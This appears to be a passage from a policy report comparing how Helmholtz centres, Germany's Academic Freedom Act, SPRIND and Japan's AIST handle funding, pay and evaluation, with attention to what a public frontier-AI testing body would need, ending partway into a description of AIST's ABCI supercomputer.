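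Defenders of the system can reply that it fixes broad topics and leaves the experiments open. A Jülich team working on artificial neural networks, for example, can study a new kind of model as soon as it appears. The senate receives annual progress reports and can recommend changes, though the Wissenschaftsrat thought the senate had limited power to impose them.

This works well for a team that already has the right people, because the system can change its research questions quickly. It works less well for a team that suddenly needs ten more, because moving staff is slow. The team would have to take those posts from another group, quite possibly at another centre with its own directors and host state, or wait until there is spare money.

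### Money outside the programmes

Helmholtz has some money for ideas that were not foreseen when its programmes were planned. Its statutes require adequate room for such ideas, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Program orientation*. Each centre has some funds that are not tied to a programme, and it can use them to strengthen a programme or for something else. These funds are probably the quickest source of money for a new idea, because the centre doesn't have to win a competition first.

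The president's Initiative and Networking Fund is the main reserve for the association as a whole. The centres provide the money, which the governments list separately in their grants, and the head office runs the fund. It has held competitions every year since 2003, with international reviewers. Projects last at most five years, and a centre usually has to match the fund's contribution. The fund doesn't pay for work that a programme already covers.

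Before the third period, the research fields looked for promising new subjects, and the fund supported some of them through a trial phase. Several later became part of the regular programmes. This lets Helmholtz test an idea before committing institutional money to it for years.

But the fund is small. It had €79 million for more than 350 projects in 2021, an average of less than €230,000 each. At the time, Helmholtz planned to reduce the fund to €50 million from 2024, which is little more than 1% of Helmholtz's joint public grant for 2025.

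If Helmholtz wanted a team of 12 to test AI agents in 2029, at €1.2 million a year, the team would cost more than five times as much as the average project in 2021. The fund could pay for the first two or three people after its next competition, but the centre would have to find the rest of the money. A body that tests frontier AI would need a much larger reserve that it could spend within weeks, because new models can be released between annual competitions.

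### What has changed, and what might

Helmholtz has adopted several of the Wissenschaftsrat's 2015 recommendations. Funding periods now last seven years, and reviewers judge past science and future plans separately. The Wissenschaftsrat had also complained that research fields lacked their own strategic advisers. From 2026, the chairs of the 2025 panels are to join an advisory board for their research field, which will meet once a year. For AI, these boards may matter more than the formal evaluations because they allow outsiders to question a plan before its seven years are over.

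The hardest recommendation to carry out was for reviews to noticeably affect programme budgets. A real cut would mean fewer posts at a legally independent centre, and the state that hosts the centre would have good reason to object. Such cuts become more likely if the 3% annual increase ends, because the senate could then reward one programme only by taking money from another.

The changes under way in 2026 are more modest. Helmholtz's Aufbruch 26 strategy includes a new science communication unit, according to the Helmholtz Association's *Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft gründet Media Lab*. That will not affect how research programmes get their money. The Earth and Environment field is developing a common way to plan and evaluate the benefits of its research to society. Its experts started on guidelines at a workshop in June (Helmholtz Earth and Environment, *Societal Impact in PoF V*, 2026).

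That field also plans to put all its research into a single programme, called One Earth, from 2028. This should make it easier for oceanographers, geologists and climate scientists at different centres to work together. With only one programme in the field, any competition for money will have to be among the topics within it.

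## How much freedom over pay and budgets did Germany's 2012 Academic Freedom Act give?

The 2012 act gave the Helmholtz centres a good deal of freedom over their budgets but very little over pay. A centre can move money from equipment to staff and carry some over to later years. But it can pay a scientist more than a comparable federal employee only if the extra money comes from outside the German state, and research organisations have seldom used that option.

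The act, called the *Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz* in German, is a law to make budget rules more flexible for scientific institutions outside universities, as its long title states. Its short name could suggest that it governs what scientists may study, a freedom the constitution already protects. The federal government (Bundesregierung) calls it the Freedom of Science Act in English, as in *Freedom of Science Act expanded*.

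### The rules before the act

Before the reforms, a research centre typically received its federal grant as a line-item budget, with separate sums for salaries, materials, travel and equipment. It needed permission to move money between them. A staffing plan listed the posts it could fill and the grade of each. Money left at the end of the year usually went back to the treasury. A centre that saved €300,000 on a microscope could not simply use the money to hire three physicists, because it was budgeted for equipment and the staffing plan had no posts for them. The government began to loosen these rules through its annual budgets from 2009, and the act made the changes permanent.

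Pay follows the TVöD, the collective agreement for federal and municipal employees. Scientists usually start in grade 13, and the highest regular grade is 15. After many years in grade 15, an employee earns roughly €8,000 a month in 2026, or about €100,000 a year with the annual bonus.

Most centres have not signed the TVöD. They apply it voluntarily by referring to it in each employment contract, as Keller (2026) explained to a Bundestag committee for the education union GEW in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Dr. Andreas Keller*. KIT is an exception, as are DESY and Hereon, which belong to an employers' association. A state law binds GEOMAR to public-sector pay agreements.

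The ban on better pay stops a centre that applies the scale voluntarily from ignoring it when it needs a specialist. Under the federal Budget Act, which parliament passes every year, a ministry can give institutional funding only on condition that the recipient treats its staff no better than comparable federal employees. The ban also covers bodies that receive only project grants, provided that public grants pay for most of their total spending.

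The ban is meant to make bodies use public money economically, according to dpa-AFX's *Forschungseinrichtungen dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen*. It also stops a ministry from getting around its own pay scale by giving a grant to an outside body that pays more.

### What the act covers

Section 2 of the act lists the employers it covers in 11 entries. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026), a bill to amend the act, reproduces the list. All the Helmholtz centres share one entry and all the Leibniz institutes share another, which makes about 120 institutions in total. The other entries include Max Planck, Fraunhofer, the German Research Foundation and two national academies.

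The act does not cover universities or ministry agencies such as BSI and PTB. In May 2012, the cabinet decided to seek similar flexibility for the agencies.

The act's budget provisions matter most from day to day. They give a centre a global budget, which it can largely divide as it chooses between staff, running costs and investment. The detailed staffing plan is now mostly non-binding. A centre that saves money on a microscope can spend it on physicists, though a one-off saving won't pay for permanent jobs. The CEA can't add staff once it reaches its employment ceiling, even if it has the money.

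With a global budget, a centre does not have to ask about individual transfers. But the ministry still approves its yearly business plan, so the centre cannot change direction without the ministry knowing.

Other provisions simplify the approval a centre needs to take shares in a company, and let centres with enough expertise run building projects with less involvement from state building authorities. These provisions make it easier to found a spin-off or build a computer hall, but they do not help a centre hire the people to work there.

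### Better pay, but with whose money?

Section 4 of the act contains the exception to the ban on better pay. It has three conditions:

- the money for the higher pay must not come, "directly or indirectly", from German public funds;
- the employee must be a scientist, or make a substantial contribution to planning, carrying out or evaluating research;
- the Budget Act for that year must allow the exception.

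The word "indirectly" closes a loophole. If a ministry gives a software company a research grant and the company uses part of it to commission work from a Helmholtz centre, that money would presumably not count, because it was originally public even though the centre's contract is with a private firm.

The condition on staff is awkward for AI research. An engineer who designs tests for a model would qualify, but someone who keeps the computing cluster running might not, because the exception excludes staff with general administrative or infrastructure duties. A lawyer who negotiates access to unreleased models would almost certainly not qualify, even though companies also want to hire such lawyers.

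The yearly condition protects parliament's control over spending. It also means a centre cannot be certain the exception will still apply three years into an employee's contract.

### Hiring a machine-learning researcher

Suppose a Helmholtz centre wants to hire a machine-learning researcher who asks for €160,000 a year. A comparable federal employee would earn at most about €100,000, so the centre has to find a way to pay the other €60,000.

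| Source of money | What the centre may pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its federal and state grant | About €100,000 | The ban applies in full |
| A project grant from a German ministry | About €100,000 | This is German public money too |
| A contract with a company | €160,000, if the company's money covers the extra €60,000 | The extra pay needs a new source when the contract ends |
| An EU grant, under the 2026 reform | €160,000, if EU funding rules allow it | Those rules may not allow it |
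| A joint professorship | Perhaps €130,000 | The researcher needs a university appointment |

Section 4 also covers parts of salaries, so the centre can pay €100,000 from its grant and take only the supplement from the company's contract. Over three years, the contract would have to bring in €180,000 for the supplement, on top of the cost of the work itself. After that, the centre needs another contract, or the researcher takes a pay cut of more than a third.

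This arrangement would create a further problem for a body that tests frontier AI, because the companies most likely to pay for its work are the AI developers whose models it is supposed to judge. A large private donation would avoid part of the conflict, but few public laboratories can count on one.

Joint professors are paid on a separate salary scale for professors. The university typically employs the researcher, often as a civil servant, and the centre reimburses the cost. Basic pay in the top grade, W3, is roughly €8,000 a month, though it varies between states. The university can add allowances to attract a candidate, and an extra €3,000 a month would bring the total to €132,000 a year. A civil servant keeps more of this than an employee would because civil servants pay no pension contributions.

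This makes the professorship the most generous offer a centre can fund from German public money. But the university has to agree, the appointment procedure can easily take a year, and the candidate needs an academic record. Many of the engineers who know most about frontier models have spent their careers in companies and would not get through a university's selection committee.

### Who has used the pay exception?

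Very few employees have benefited from the exception. The 2025 monitoring report on the Pact for Research and Innovation, which Keller quotes, found that the research organisations considered it valuable but that only Fraunhofer had used it, giving 180 people allowances to recruit or keep them. They make up about 0.6% of Fraunhofer's staff, and the report describes them as managers (*Führungskräfte*), not technical specialists.

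Keller concluded from these figures that there was little need to extend the exception to more institutions. The figures also fit the opposite view, that the exception is too narrow to be useful. Fraunhofer's position gives this view some support, since Fraunhofer earns far more from companies than Helmholtz does.

Lack of private money cannot be the whole explanation, though. One percent of Helmholtz's business income in 2024 would have paid about 33 researchers a supplement of €60,000 each. A more likely obstacle is that this income is spread over many contracts, each with its own costs to cover. A centre's managers may also hesitate to pay one researcher 60% more than a colleague. The CEA faced a similar problem when it raised starting salaries and then had to give existing staff catch-up increases.

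Keller prefers another way around the ban. Since 2025, the Budget Act has allowed recipients of institutional funding to offer better terms if a collective agreement provides for them. If the research organisations signed such an agreement, they could negotiate higher pay for scarce specialists, and Keller argues that section 4 would then be unnecessary. GEW has an interest in this solution because it would be one of the unions negotiating the agreement. But the solution does have an advantage over section 4, because the higher pay could come from the grant. The governments that fund the centres would have to accept the cost, and a union would probably want something for lower-paid staff in return.

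The union has reason to ask, because the ban prevents centres from paying more than the federal rate but not from paying less. Doctoral researchers commonly receive about 65% of the TVöD rate for a full-time contract, according to Keller, and more than 20,000 of them earn less than the scale provides.

Job security may matter as much as salary for some recruits. Keller calculates that 58.7% of scientists in grades 13 to 15 at the four large research organisations had fixed-term contracts in 2024, excluding doctoral researchers, and 80.8% did in grade 13. A centre with a global budget can offer permanent contracts from its grant without breaking any rule on better pay. These contracts won't persuade people who care only about money, but few CEA staff resign despite the tight limits on their pay.

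### Keeping money for next year

Under the Federal Budget Code, parliament can designate part of a grant for self-administration (*Selbstbewirtschaftung*). A centre can carry these funds into later years and move them between approved purposes as its plans change (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). An ordinary appropriation expires with the budget year, so a laboratory whose new computer arrives in February instead of December could lose the money for it. Managers who expect to lose money have a strong reason to spend it in December on things they need less.

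The federal audit office has long been wary of such funds. Once a ministry transfers money for self-administration, it counts as spent in the federal accounts, and Parliament can't easily use it for anything else, although the centre may not need it for another two years. If balances keep growing while the grant rises by 3% a year, the centres appear to be asking for money faster than they can use it.

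Large scientific equipment rarely arrives on schedule, which explains the centres' unspent investment money much better than their unspent money for salaries and electricity. The carry-over limits that the Helmholtz Association promised in 2025, 60% for investment money and 7% for operating money, reflect this difference.

The size of the freeze implies that the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin had an operating budget of about €132 million and an investment budget of about €30 million. If the limits applied to each centre separately, the Berlin centre could carry over about €9 million of operating money and €18 million for investment.

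This division suits a centre that buys its own supercomputer, since the purchase counts as investment. It works less well for an AI team that rents computing power from a cloud provider, because rent is an operating cost. If a team set aside €5 million to test a new model and the developer delayed the release from November to February, the unspent money would take up more than half of what the Berlin centre could carry over for all its operating costs.

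### The reform of 2026

The latest reform began with institutes that the 2012 act left out. Germany has many small non-profit laboratories that work closely with industry and receive federal project grants but no permanent federal funding. Those that paid their leading researchers above the public scale generally could not take part in federal programmes, according to the Bundestag's *Novellierung des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026). In February 2024 their association welcomed a change to the Budget Act as a likely solution. But institutes still had to apply for individual exemptions, a practice that the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's *Gräßle/Müller* later criticised as state "nanomanagement".

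In August 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, proposed its own amendment, which would have extended the pay exception to any non-university scientific institution that got most of its money from public grants. The federal government preferred to limit the extension to non-profit research bodies that received no federal institutional funding. In March 2026 it rejected a later attempt by the Bundesrat to widen the bill, because it wanted to decide separately which permanently funded bodies deserved the exception.

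The Bundestag passed the reform on 24 September 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 16 October. It makes three main changes:

- Non-profit research bodies that receive only project funding from the federal government can use the pay exception without applying case by case.
- The list of named institutions grows from 11 entries to 15. The new ones include the large research centres for chemistry and astrophysics that the government is setting up.
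- Institutions can use EU grants for higher pay, if EU funding rules allow it.

*Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz stärkt Fachkräftegewinnung*, published by the SPD parliamentary group, estimates that more than 100 institutes will benefit. Baden-Württemberg's research minister, Petra Olschowski, put the number at 150 in the Bundesrat.

The Helmholtz centres already had the exception, so only the change on EU money helps them. A centre could now pay its machine-learning researcher's supplement from a European research grant, without relying on an AI company. The effect will depend on the EU's rules, because a grant that reimburses only a person's usual salary may leave no room for a supplement. Higher pay still cannot come from German taxes, as bildungsklick's *Künftig mehr Spielraum bei Gehältern in der Forschung* (2026) points out.

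A new AI testing body could not automatically use the exception either. If the federal government funded it permanently, parliament would have to add it to the list by name. If it relied on project grants, it would have to count as a research institution, which, according to the bill, means it can choose its methods freely and normally publishes its results. A body that kept most of its findings secret for security reasons might not qualify.

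Of the opposition parties, Die Linke voted against the reform in committee because it thought the changes would mainly help top earners. It also objected to the removal of a clause that required the research and finance ministries to agree on instruments for steering the institutions, according to Haufe's *Forschungsausschuss billigt Reform des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes* (2026). The Greens voted for the reform, but the majority rejected their amendment requiring the research ministry to report by March 2028 on whether the reform had reduced bureaucracy. That is a pity, because most of the research organisations have not used the pay exception, and it deserves a proper review before anyone assumes that more will use it now.

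### SPRIND can decide for itself

SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, has considerably more freedom. It funds risky inventions and is a limited company wholly owned by the federal government. In 2023 parliament passed a separate law for it, the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz*.

Section 5 of that law lets SPRIND itself decide to pay staff more than comparable federal employees when there are compelling reasons. According to Pralle and colleagues, legislators reasoned that in very competitive fields an employer has to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. A Helmholtz centre, by contrast, has to show where the extra money comes from. SPRIND could presumably offer the machine-learning researcher €160,000 from its federal allocation if its reasons were good enough.

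Section 3(2) places 30% of SPRIND's yearly federal allocation under self-administration. If the allocation were €200 million, SPRIND could carry up to €60 million of it into later years. This gives SPRIND much more room than the Helmholtz centres have for salaries, services and other running costs, although the limits are not directly comparable because the Helmholtz rules separate operating money from investment. The other 70% stays under the ordinary yearly rules, so parliament keeps control of most of the money.

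If SPRIND, a Helmholtz centre and a federal agency could all pay what they liked, they would partly bid against each other with taxpayers' money, because higher public pay will not much increase the supply of experienced AI researchers. This is a fair argument against giving every research body the same pay freedom. But public employers also have to compete with private companies, so it is a better reason to limit the exemption to a few bodies with an unusual need than to refuse it altogether.

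Pralle and colleagues emphasise that SPRIND's freedoms come from its special law, not from its status as a company. Many Helmholtz centres are companies too, and the ban still applies to them. Groups that want to copy the model for a German AI institute, such as the non-profit Kira in *AI Security Institute* (2025), therefore ask for an exemption from the ban as well as the company form. Two ministers could found such a company without waiting for parliament, but it would start under the ordinary pay rules, so its first job offers could not exceed what a federal employee could earn.

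## How did Japan turn state laboratories into agencies?

In 2001, Japan moved its trade ministry's laboratories into a separate agency, AIST, to make them run more efficiently. It then spent much of the 2010s changing the rules, because lawmakers concluded that a system built for efficiency was poorly suited to managing research. AIST now has its own employment contracts and legal permission to pay outstanding scientists more. On average, though, its researchers still earn only slightly more than civil servants.

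### Separating policy from execution

In the late 1990s, the Japanese government wanted smaller ministries. Reformers thought that ministries should decide policy and leave separate bodies to carry it out, an idea they took partly from Britain's executive agencies. The general act of July 1999 created a legal form for these bodies, the incorporated administrative agency. Each agency is a public body outside its ministry, but the ministry directs it through multi-year objectives and plans.

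Under Article 2 of the general act, such an agency can do work that the public needs done reliably but that the state does not have to do directly. The work must also be something that private bodies might fail to do or that a single body should do alone. Maintaining Japan's measurement standards easily qualifies, because factories need an agreed kilogram, the state does not have to maintain it directly, and competing standards would defeat the purpose. Diplomacy does not qualify, because the state has to conduct it itself.

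The general act contains only the rules common to all agencies. Under Article 1, each agency also has its own law, which sets out its name, purpose and range of work. AIST's law is Act No. 203 of 1999. Parliament can therefore change AIST's tasks without affecting other agencies, or reform all agencies at once through the general act.

### The trade ministry's laboratories become AIST

The trade ministry used to run its laboratories through an internal division, the Agency of Industrial Science and Technology. In April 2001 the government merged 15 of these laboratories and a training institute for weights and measures into AIST. The laboratories had worked on subjects as different as geology, electronics and materials.

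One president now ran all the laboratories. The ministry paid AIST an operating grant without earmarking it for particular purposes, so the president could move money between fields. AIST could also carry unspent grant money from year to year within a planning term, but needed the minister's approval to keep what was left when the term ended.

### Leaving the civil service

AIST's researchers remained civil servants for its first four years, because the general act originally let some agencies keep that status for their staff. The researchers moved to employment contracts in April 2005, at the start of AIST's second term. AIST's own pay rules for permanent staff date from 1 April 2005, as do separate rules for fixed-term staff, which allow it to pay some of them an annual salary.

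AIST could now recruit as an ordinary employer. In the year to March 2026 it hired 151 new researchers, all with postgraduate degrees and 123 with doctorates. About 170 of its 2,300 or so researchers are foreigners, from 40 countries. State laboratories whose researchers are civil servants have less freedom. The *Act on Improving the Capacity, and the Efficient Promotion of Research* (2008), in Japanese Law Translation's English text of the law as it stood in 2014, bars foreigners from heading them.

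Under ordinary Japanese labour law, someone who has worked on fixed-term contracts for more than five years can ask for a permanent one. In 2013, parliament raised the limit to ten years for researchers, engineers and research managers at research agencies and universities, according to an outline of the amendment. The longer limit lets a team finish a long project without losing people halfway. It also lets AIST keep a specialist in an insecure job for a decade, which is a weak offer to someone with a permanent post at a company.

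Secondment became more complicated once AIST and the ministry were separate employers. Japanese employers commonly pay a lump sum on retirement that grows with length of service, so a researcher who changes employer mid-career can lose a good part of it. Under the 2008 act, research agencies and national universities were to consider either adding together a researcher's years at both institutions or paying the retirement money in advance, by the month or year. AIST's rules also provide for "mixed salaries", a term Japanese institutions use when two employers share a researcher.

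The government still seconds officials to AIST's top management. In the year to March 2026, two of AIST's three full-time directors at any one time were on secondment, according to AIST's disclosure of directors' pay. Such directors understand what ministers need and can explain AIST's work to them. But they presumably expect to return to government, which gives them a reason not to upset it.

### How the minister sets objectives and grades results

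The minister of economy, trade and industry controls AIST through a cycle of four steps:

1. The minister sets objectives for a term of several years.
2. AIST writes a plan to meet them, which the minister approves, and then a more detailed plan for each year.
3. At the end of each year AIST assesses its own results, both overall and item by item, as in its self-assessment for the year to March 2025. The minister then gives it a grade from S, the highest, to D.
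4. Before the term ends, the minister judges the results of the whole term and decides whether AIST's work should continue.

The annual grade directly affects the president's pay. One part of the bonus is the basic monthly salary of ¥1,224,000, multiplied by 3.025 and then by a percentage that depends on the grade. The table gives the maximum for each grade.

| Minister's grade | Highest percentage | Highest performance bonus |
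|---|---|---|
| S | 150% | ¥5.6 million |
| A | 125% | ¥4.6 million |
| B | 100% | ¥3.7 million |
| C | 80% | ¥3.0 million |
| D | 50% | ¥1.9 million |

The gap in the president's bonus between an S and a D is about ¥3.7 million, or 15% of the ¥25.3 million the president earned in the year to March 2026. That is a noticeable amount, but someone motivated mainly by money would not have taken the job. The president's bonuses that year came to ¥6.95 million, of which about ¥2.1 million seems to have been a fixed seasonal payment. The remaining ¥4.8 million or so is more than a B would allow, so the minister had probably given AIST an A or an S for the last year of its fifth term.

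The president also considers the grade when setting other senior managers' bonuses, and the minister considers AIST's results when setting a multiplier for their retirement pay. A vice-president who left in March 2025 after eight years received ¥10.3 million with a multiplier of 1.1, about ¥0.9 million more than a neutral multiplier would have given.

Grades affect AIST's funding less directly. Parliament votes the operating grant every year, and no grade automatically raises or lowers it. A good grade helps the ministry argue for more money, but so does research in a fashionable field. The supplementary budget for semiconductors and AI, for example, probably had more to do with industrial policy than with AIST's grades.

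The review at the end of a term could in principle have much larger consequences. Article 35-7 of the general act requires the minister to consider whether the agency and its work are still necessary. The minister must consult a council of research advisers before deciding, and can then end some of the work, transfer it elsewhere or abolish the agency.

A government-wide evaluation committee checks the ministry's work. The minister must send the committee the results of the review and publish them. The committee can recommend that the minister change or end the agency's main activities, and it reports these recommendations to the prime minister. It can also ask what the minister has done in response. This is a sensible safeguard, because a ministry that has relied on a laboratory for decades is unlikely to be its most critical reviewer.

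### From the fifth term to the sixth

AIST's fifth term ran from April 2020 to March 2025. Its president, Kazuhiko Ishimura, spent much of it on management, including creating the subsidiary AIST Solutions. In AIST's annual report for 2025, he presents the fifth term as having built the organization that must produce results in the sixth. He also admits that AIST still has "a long way to go" in quality and scale.

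For the sixth term, which runs to March 2032, the minister gave AIST the mission of continuously creating innovations that help solve social problems and make Japanese industry more competitive. Almost any applied research would fit this mission, so the minister can hardly grade AIST against it. The more specific commitments in AIST's plan therefore matter more.

To carry out its mission, AIST chose three social problems, identified the technologies needed to solve them, and selected research topics to which several of its departments could contribute. It then set up seven research centres for these topics and placed them directly under its research strategy headquarters. The minister decided the general purpose, while AIST's managers had considerable say over the problems, the centres and who worked in them.

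Ishimura also wants a better balance between the operating grant, competitive public funding and private money. The state provided 84% of AIST's income in the year to March 2026, although the supplementary budget made that share unusually high. An agency with several sources of income can survive a cut in one of them. But the minister's objectives may have less influence on a department that gets most of its money from companies.

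The sixth term is as long as a Helmholtz funding period, but the ministry approved a change to AIST's plan after only a year.

### Why efficiency rules suited research badly

The original system treated a laboratory much like an office that issues certificates. If such an office can process the same number of certificates with fewer staff, its ministry can reasonably reduce its grant. Ministries typically expected agencies to save about 1% a year on their main activities and 3% on overheads. At those rates, a research budget of ¥10 billion falls to about ¥9.0 billion after ten years, and overheads of ¥1 billion fall to about ¥740 million. New funding could make up for the loss, but it came with new tasks.

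Research managers had few good ways to make such savings. Once a laboratory has turned off lights and bought cheaper equipment, the easiest way to save more is to leave posts empty. This hurts young researchers most, because senior ones already have permanent jobs.

The short terms were another difficulty. The general act first gave agencies terms of three to five years, and AIST's first term lasted four. A team that started work on a new battery material at the start of a term had to report results before it could know whether the material would survive years of use. Its safest course was to promise something it had nearly finished. The government's summary of the 2016 act lists the features that make research hard to manage this way: it takes a long time, its results are uncertain and unpredictable, and outsiders find it hard to judge.

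Parliament had accepted much of this argument by 2013. The amendment that introduced the ten-year limit also committed the government to create a new kind of research agency, with management of the highest international standard and rules suited to research. It called for enough money for high-risk research, and for specialist evaluations that considered international standards and the novelty of the work.

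The government responded by changing the general act, and the new rules took effect in April 2015. They divided agencies into three types.

| | Medium-term objectives agency | National research and development agency | Administrative execution agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Good public services that meet people's needs | Research that raises Japan's scientific level and benefits the public | Government work that needs close supervision |
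| Length of objectives | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 7 years | 1 year |
| Staff are civil servants | No | No | Yes |
| Example | IPA, which hosts Japan's AI safety institute | AIST | National Printing Bureau |

Research agencies are now legally expected to get the best possible results from their research, whereas the old rules emphasised efficient operation. Ministers must also consult scientific advisers when setting objectives and judging results. A longer term gives the battery team up to seven years before the final review, and AIST has to ask less often to keep unspent money.

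The reform left the older controls in place. AIST still receives a grade every year, and ministries continued to ask research agencies for efficiency savings, so a team with a seven-year objective can still feel pressure to show results by the following March.

### Three agencies with a special status

In 2016 parliament went further and made AIST, RIKEN and NIMS designated national research and development agencies, under a special measures act in force since 1 October that year. RIKEN works across the natural sciences, from physics to biology, and NIMS works on materials.

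According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, the government chose the three because it considered them reasonably likely, given their research record and organisation together, to produce results of the highest standard in the world. The outline sets no numerical threshold, such as a number of papers or patents, so the choice rested on an overall judgement. The bill listed the three by name and required the government to review the system, including the list, at a suitable time.

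Designation tied AIST more closely to national science policy. The prime minister drafts a basic policy for the three designated agencies after consulting the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the government's main advisory body on science, and the cabinet adopts it. AIST still has a single supervising minister, who must base its objectives on that policy and consider the council's views when setting them and evaluating AIST's results.

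The minister also gained two powers over the designated agencies.

If someone makes a revolutionary discovery, or the scientific situation in Japan or abroad changes markedly, the minister can require an agency to take the measures needed to respond quickly. A sharp rise in what AI models can do would seem to meet this condition. The minister could then tell AIST to start testing such models in the middle of a term, without waiting for new objectives.

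This would be a useful clause for a frontier AI body if it came with a reserve fund. Without one, the agency would have to take the people and computers from other projects.

The minister's other power under the 2016 act is to dismiss an agency head whose poor management leaves the agency with no prospect of world-class results. The general act already allowed a minister to dismiss a head who was unfit for office or whose poor management had made results worse. The new ground can apply even when an agency is performing adequately and its results have not fallen.

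In theory this makes the president of AIST more accountable for scientific quality. It also gives ministers a rather subjective reason to remove the president, since experts can disagree for years about which research is world-class. An AI body that may have to give ministers unwelcome advice would need a more precise test, or its head might worry that frank advice could lead to dismissal.

In return for closer control, the act offered the agencies more freedom over pay. According to the government's summary, it relaxes pay standards for people whose knowledge and experience are among the best in the world. When the agencies set a full-time researcher's pay and conditions, they must also consider how the international research community regards that person's work. The summary mentions no condition like Germany's that extra pay must come from outside the state, so AIST could presumably use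 its operating grant.

The permission had a precedent in the 2008 act, which directed research agencies to offer excellent researchers better pay than other staff where necessary, taking account of working conditions abroad. By 2026, AIST had been legally encouraged to do this for 18 years. Neither law sets aside money for it.

### How far AIST's pay has moved from the civil service

AIST's researchers earned an average of ¥10.07 million in the year to March 2026, under 4% more than the estimated ¥9.72 million for researchers in the civil service. The gap is 4.7% after adjusting for age, and 3.2% after adjusting for age, region and education. AIST's administrative and technical staff earn almost the same as civil servants after adjusting for the same three factors.

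AIST attributes the pay gap partly to its researchers' qualifications. 96.6% of them have a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 81.6% of civil-service researchers. But AIST's own figures give this explanation little support. Adjusting for education as well as age reduces the gap only from 4.7% to 4.6%. Adjusting for region has a larger effect, reducing it to 3.5%. The education adjustment may be too crude to separate a doctorate from a first degree, but these figures give little sign that AIST pays much extra for expertise.

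Starting salaries are even closer to those elsewhere.

| Monthly starting pay for researchers | AIST | Civil service | Private companies with 500 or more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a doctorate | ¥316,000 | ¥313,000 | ¥300,534 |
| With a master's degree | ¥263,900 | ¥273,200 | ¥280,588 |

AIST pays new researchers with doctorates slightly more than the average large company does, but it pays those with master's degrees 6% less. This is awkward because AIST greatly expanded its recruitment of people with master's degrees during its fifth term. In return, they can study for a doctorate as part of their job, and AIST pays the tuition fees. The private averages cover all kinds of companies, and an AI developer may pay far more than that.

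AIST rewards good work mainly through bonuses. Individual assessment decides, on average, about 60% of the bonus for researchers in management posts and about 47% for other researchers. AIST also pays rewards linked to private research funding. These payments create some differences between colleagues, but the range is fairly narrow. Among 282 senior researchers at team-leader level, the lowest earned ¥6.9 million and the highest ¥14.4 million.

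AIST keeps its pay scale in line with the civil service by choice, with the ministry's encouragement. The general act only requires agencies to take civil-service pay into account, a much looser rule than Germany's ban on better pay. Yet in the year to March 2026 AIST raised salaries by about 3.3% to match the official recommendation for civil servants. It also follows government practice for older staff, who give up management posts at 60 and see their basic salary fall to about 70% of its earlier level. This gives experienced specialists a good reason to leave if a company would employ them.

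The minister reviews AIST's pay every year and publishes an opinion on it. In the latest one, the minister considered the 4.7% difference appropriate but noted that it had grown by 0.6 percentage points and promised to keep watching it. Managers will think carefully before offering one person three times the average pay if a gap of less than 5% needs a written justification.

AIST's pay disclosure does not include the number of people hired on exceptional terms. Its averages also leave out fixed-term staff, the group most likely to include a highly paid specialist on an annual salary. The total wage bill is a rough check. AIST spent ¥30.1 billion on pay for its full-time staff and directors in the year to March 2026. It had 3,225 full-time staff on 1 April 2026, including those on fixed terms, which works out at about ¥9.3 million each. Any exceptional hires must therefore be few or not very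 highly paid.

A government that copied the 2016 pay clause should also make the agency publish how many people benefit from it and how much extra they receive. Germany's monitoring report at least gives the number of people, 180 at Fraunhofer. Without that number, parliament cannot tell whether an agency has found the pay freedom useless, lacked the money to use it, or been too cautious to try.

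## What have AIST's AI research centre and ABCI supercomputer achieved?

AIST has used its own AI researchers and ABCI, one of Japan's fastest computers for AI, to help Japanese companies and universities build language models that work well in Japanese. There is much less evidence that the Japanese government has learned about the most advanced foreign models from this work.

### A research centre built for industry

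AIST opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC) in May 2015. The trade ministry (METI) hoped for a cycle in which research produced commercial AI and goal-oriented basic research advanced alongside it, according to its web page *Research and Development*. AI research had also outgrown the typical Japanese university laboratory, because it needed specialists in language, images, statistics and large computers to work together. Two other state research bodies opened their own AI centres, RIKEN in 2016 and the communications institute NICT in 2017.

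AIST hired the director, Junichi Tsujii, from Microsoft Research Asia and let him keep his chair at the University of Manchester, according to AIRC's *Artificial Intelligence Research Center*. It recruited many others in the same way, without asking them to give up their old jobs. The centre grew from 77 people at its opening to 461 in January 2018, but only 100 of them were full-time AIST researchers, and 30 of those also worked elsewhere in AIST. Tsujii, in *AI Collaborating with Humans in the Real World*, lists the others:

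- 85 researchers from universities, most of them invited or part-time, and seven on joint appointments;
- 34 part-time researchers from companies;
- 117 postdoctoral researchers, research assistants and technical staff;
- 119 students, trainees and visiting collaborators, 47 of them from companies;
- six support staff.

This was a clever way for an agency with near-civil-service pay to grow quickly. It also attracted foreigners, who made up about 30% of the centre's permanent staff in 2019, compared with about 4% across AIST. But visitors take much of their knowledge home with them. By October 2019 the centre had 616 people, 155 more than in January 2018, but only about 20 of the 155 were AIST's own researchers.

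Tsujii called the centre's theme "AI embedded in the real world", by which he meant factories, hospitals and shops more than the internet. AIST's 2019 slides for a government committee describe 14 teams, whose work included robots that assemble products, satellite image analysis, elderly care, protein structures and crowd movement. One robot vision method raised recognition rates from 90% to 92% while cutting the training images it needed from 80 to fewer than 20. The language and knowledge processing team had eight permanent researchers, and the machine-learning team, which also handled quality assurance, had three.

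About 80% of the centre's research money came from outside AIST's own grant, 60% from public sources and 20% from companies, so its managers had to choose subjects that funders wanted. In the same slides, AIST admitted that it had the rigidity of a government organisation and that its rules, designed for an average research field, did not always suit AI. It was seeking exemptions for the centre.

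### Four generations of computer

AIST built the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) because few Japanese laboratories or companies could afford a large AI computer of their own. Outside users have been able to rent time on it since August 2018. The table, based on *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), shows how it grew. The speeds are theoretical maximums, in exaflops (billion billions of calculations a second), for half-precision arithmetic, which is less exact and is common in AI.

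| | In full use from | NVIDIA processors | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIC (prototype) | 2017 | 400 P100 | 0.009 exaflops |
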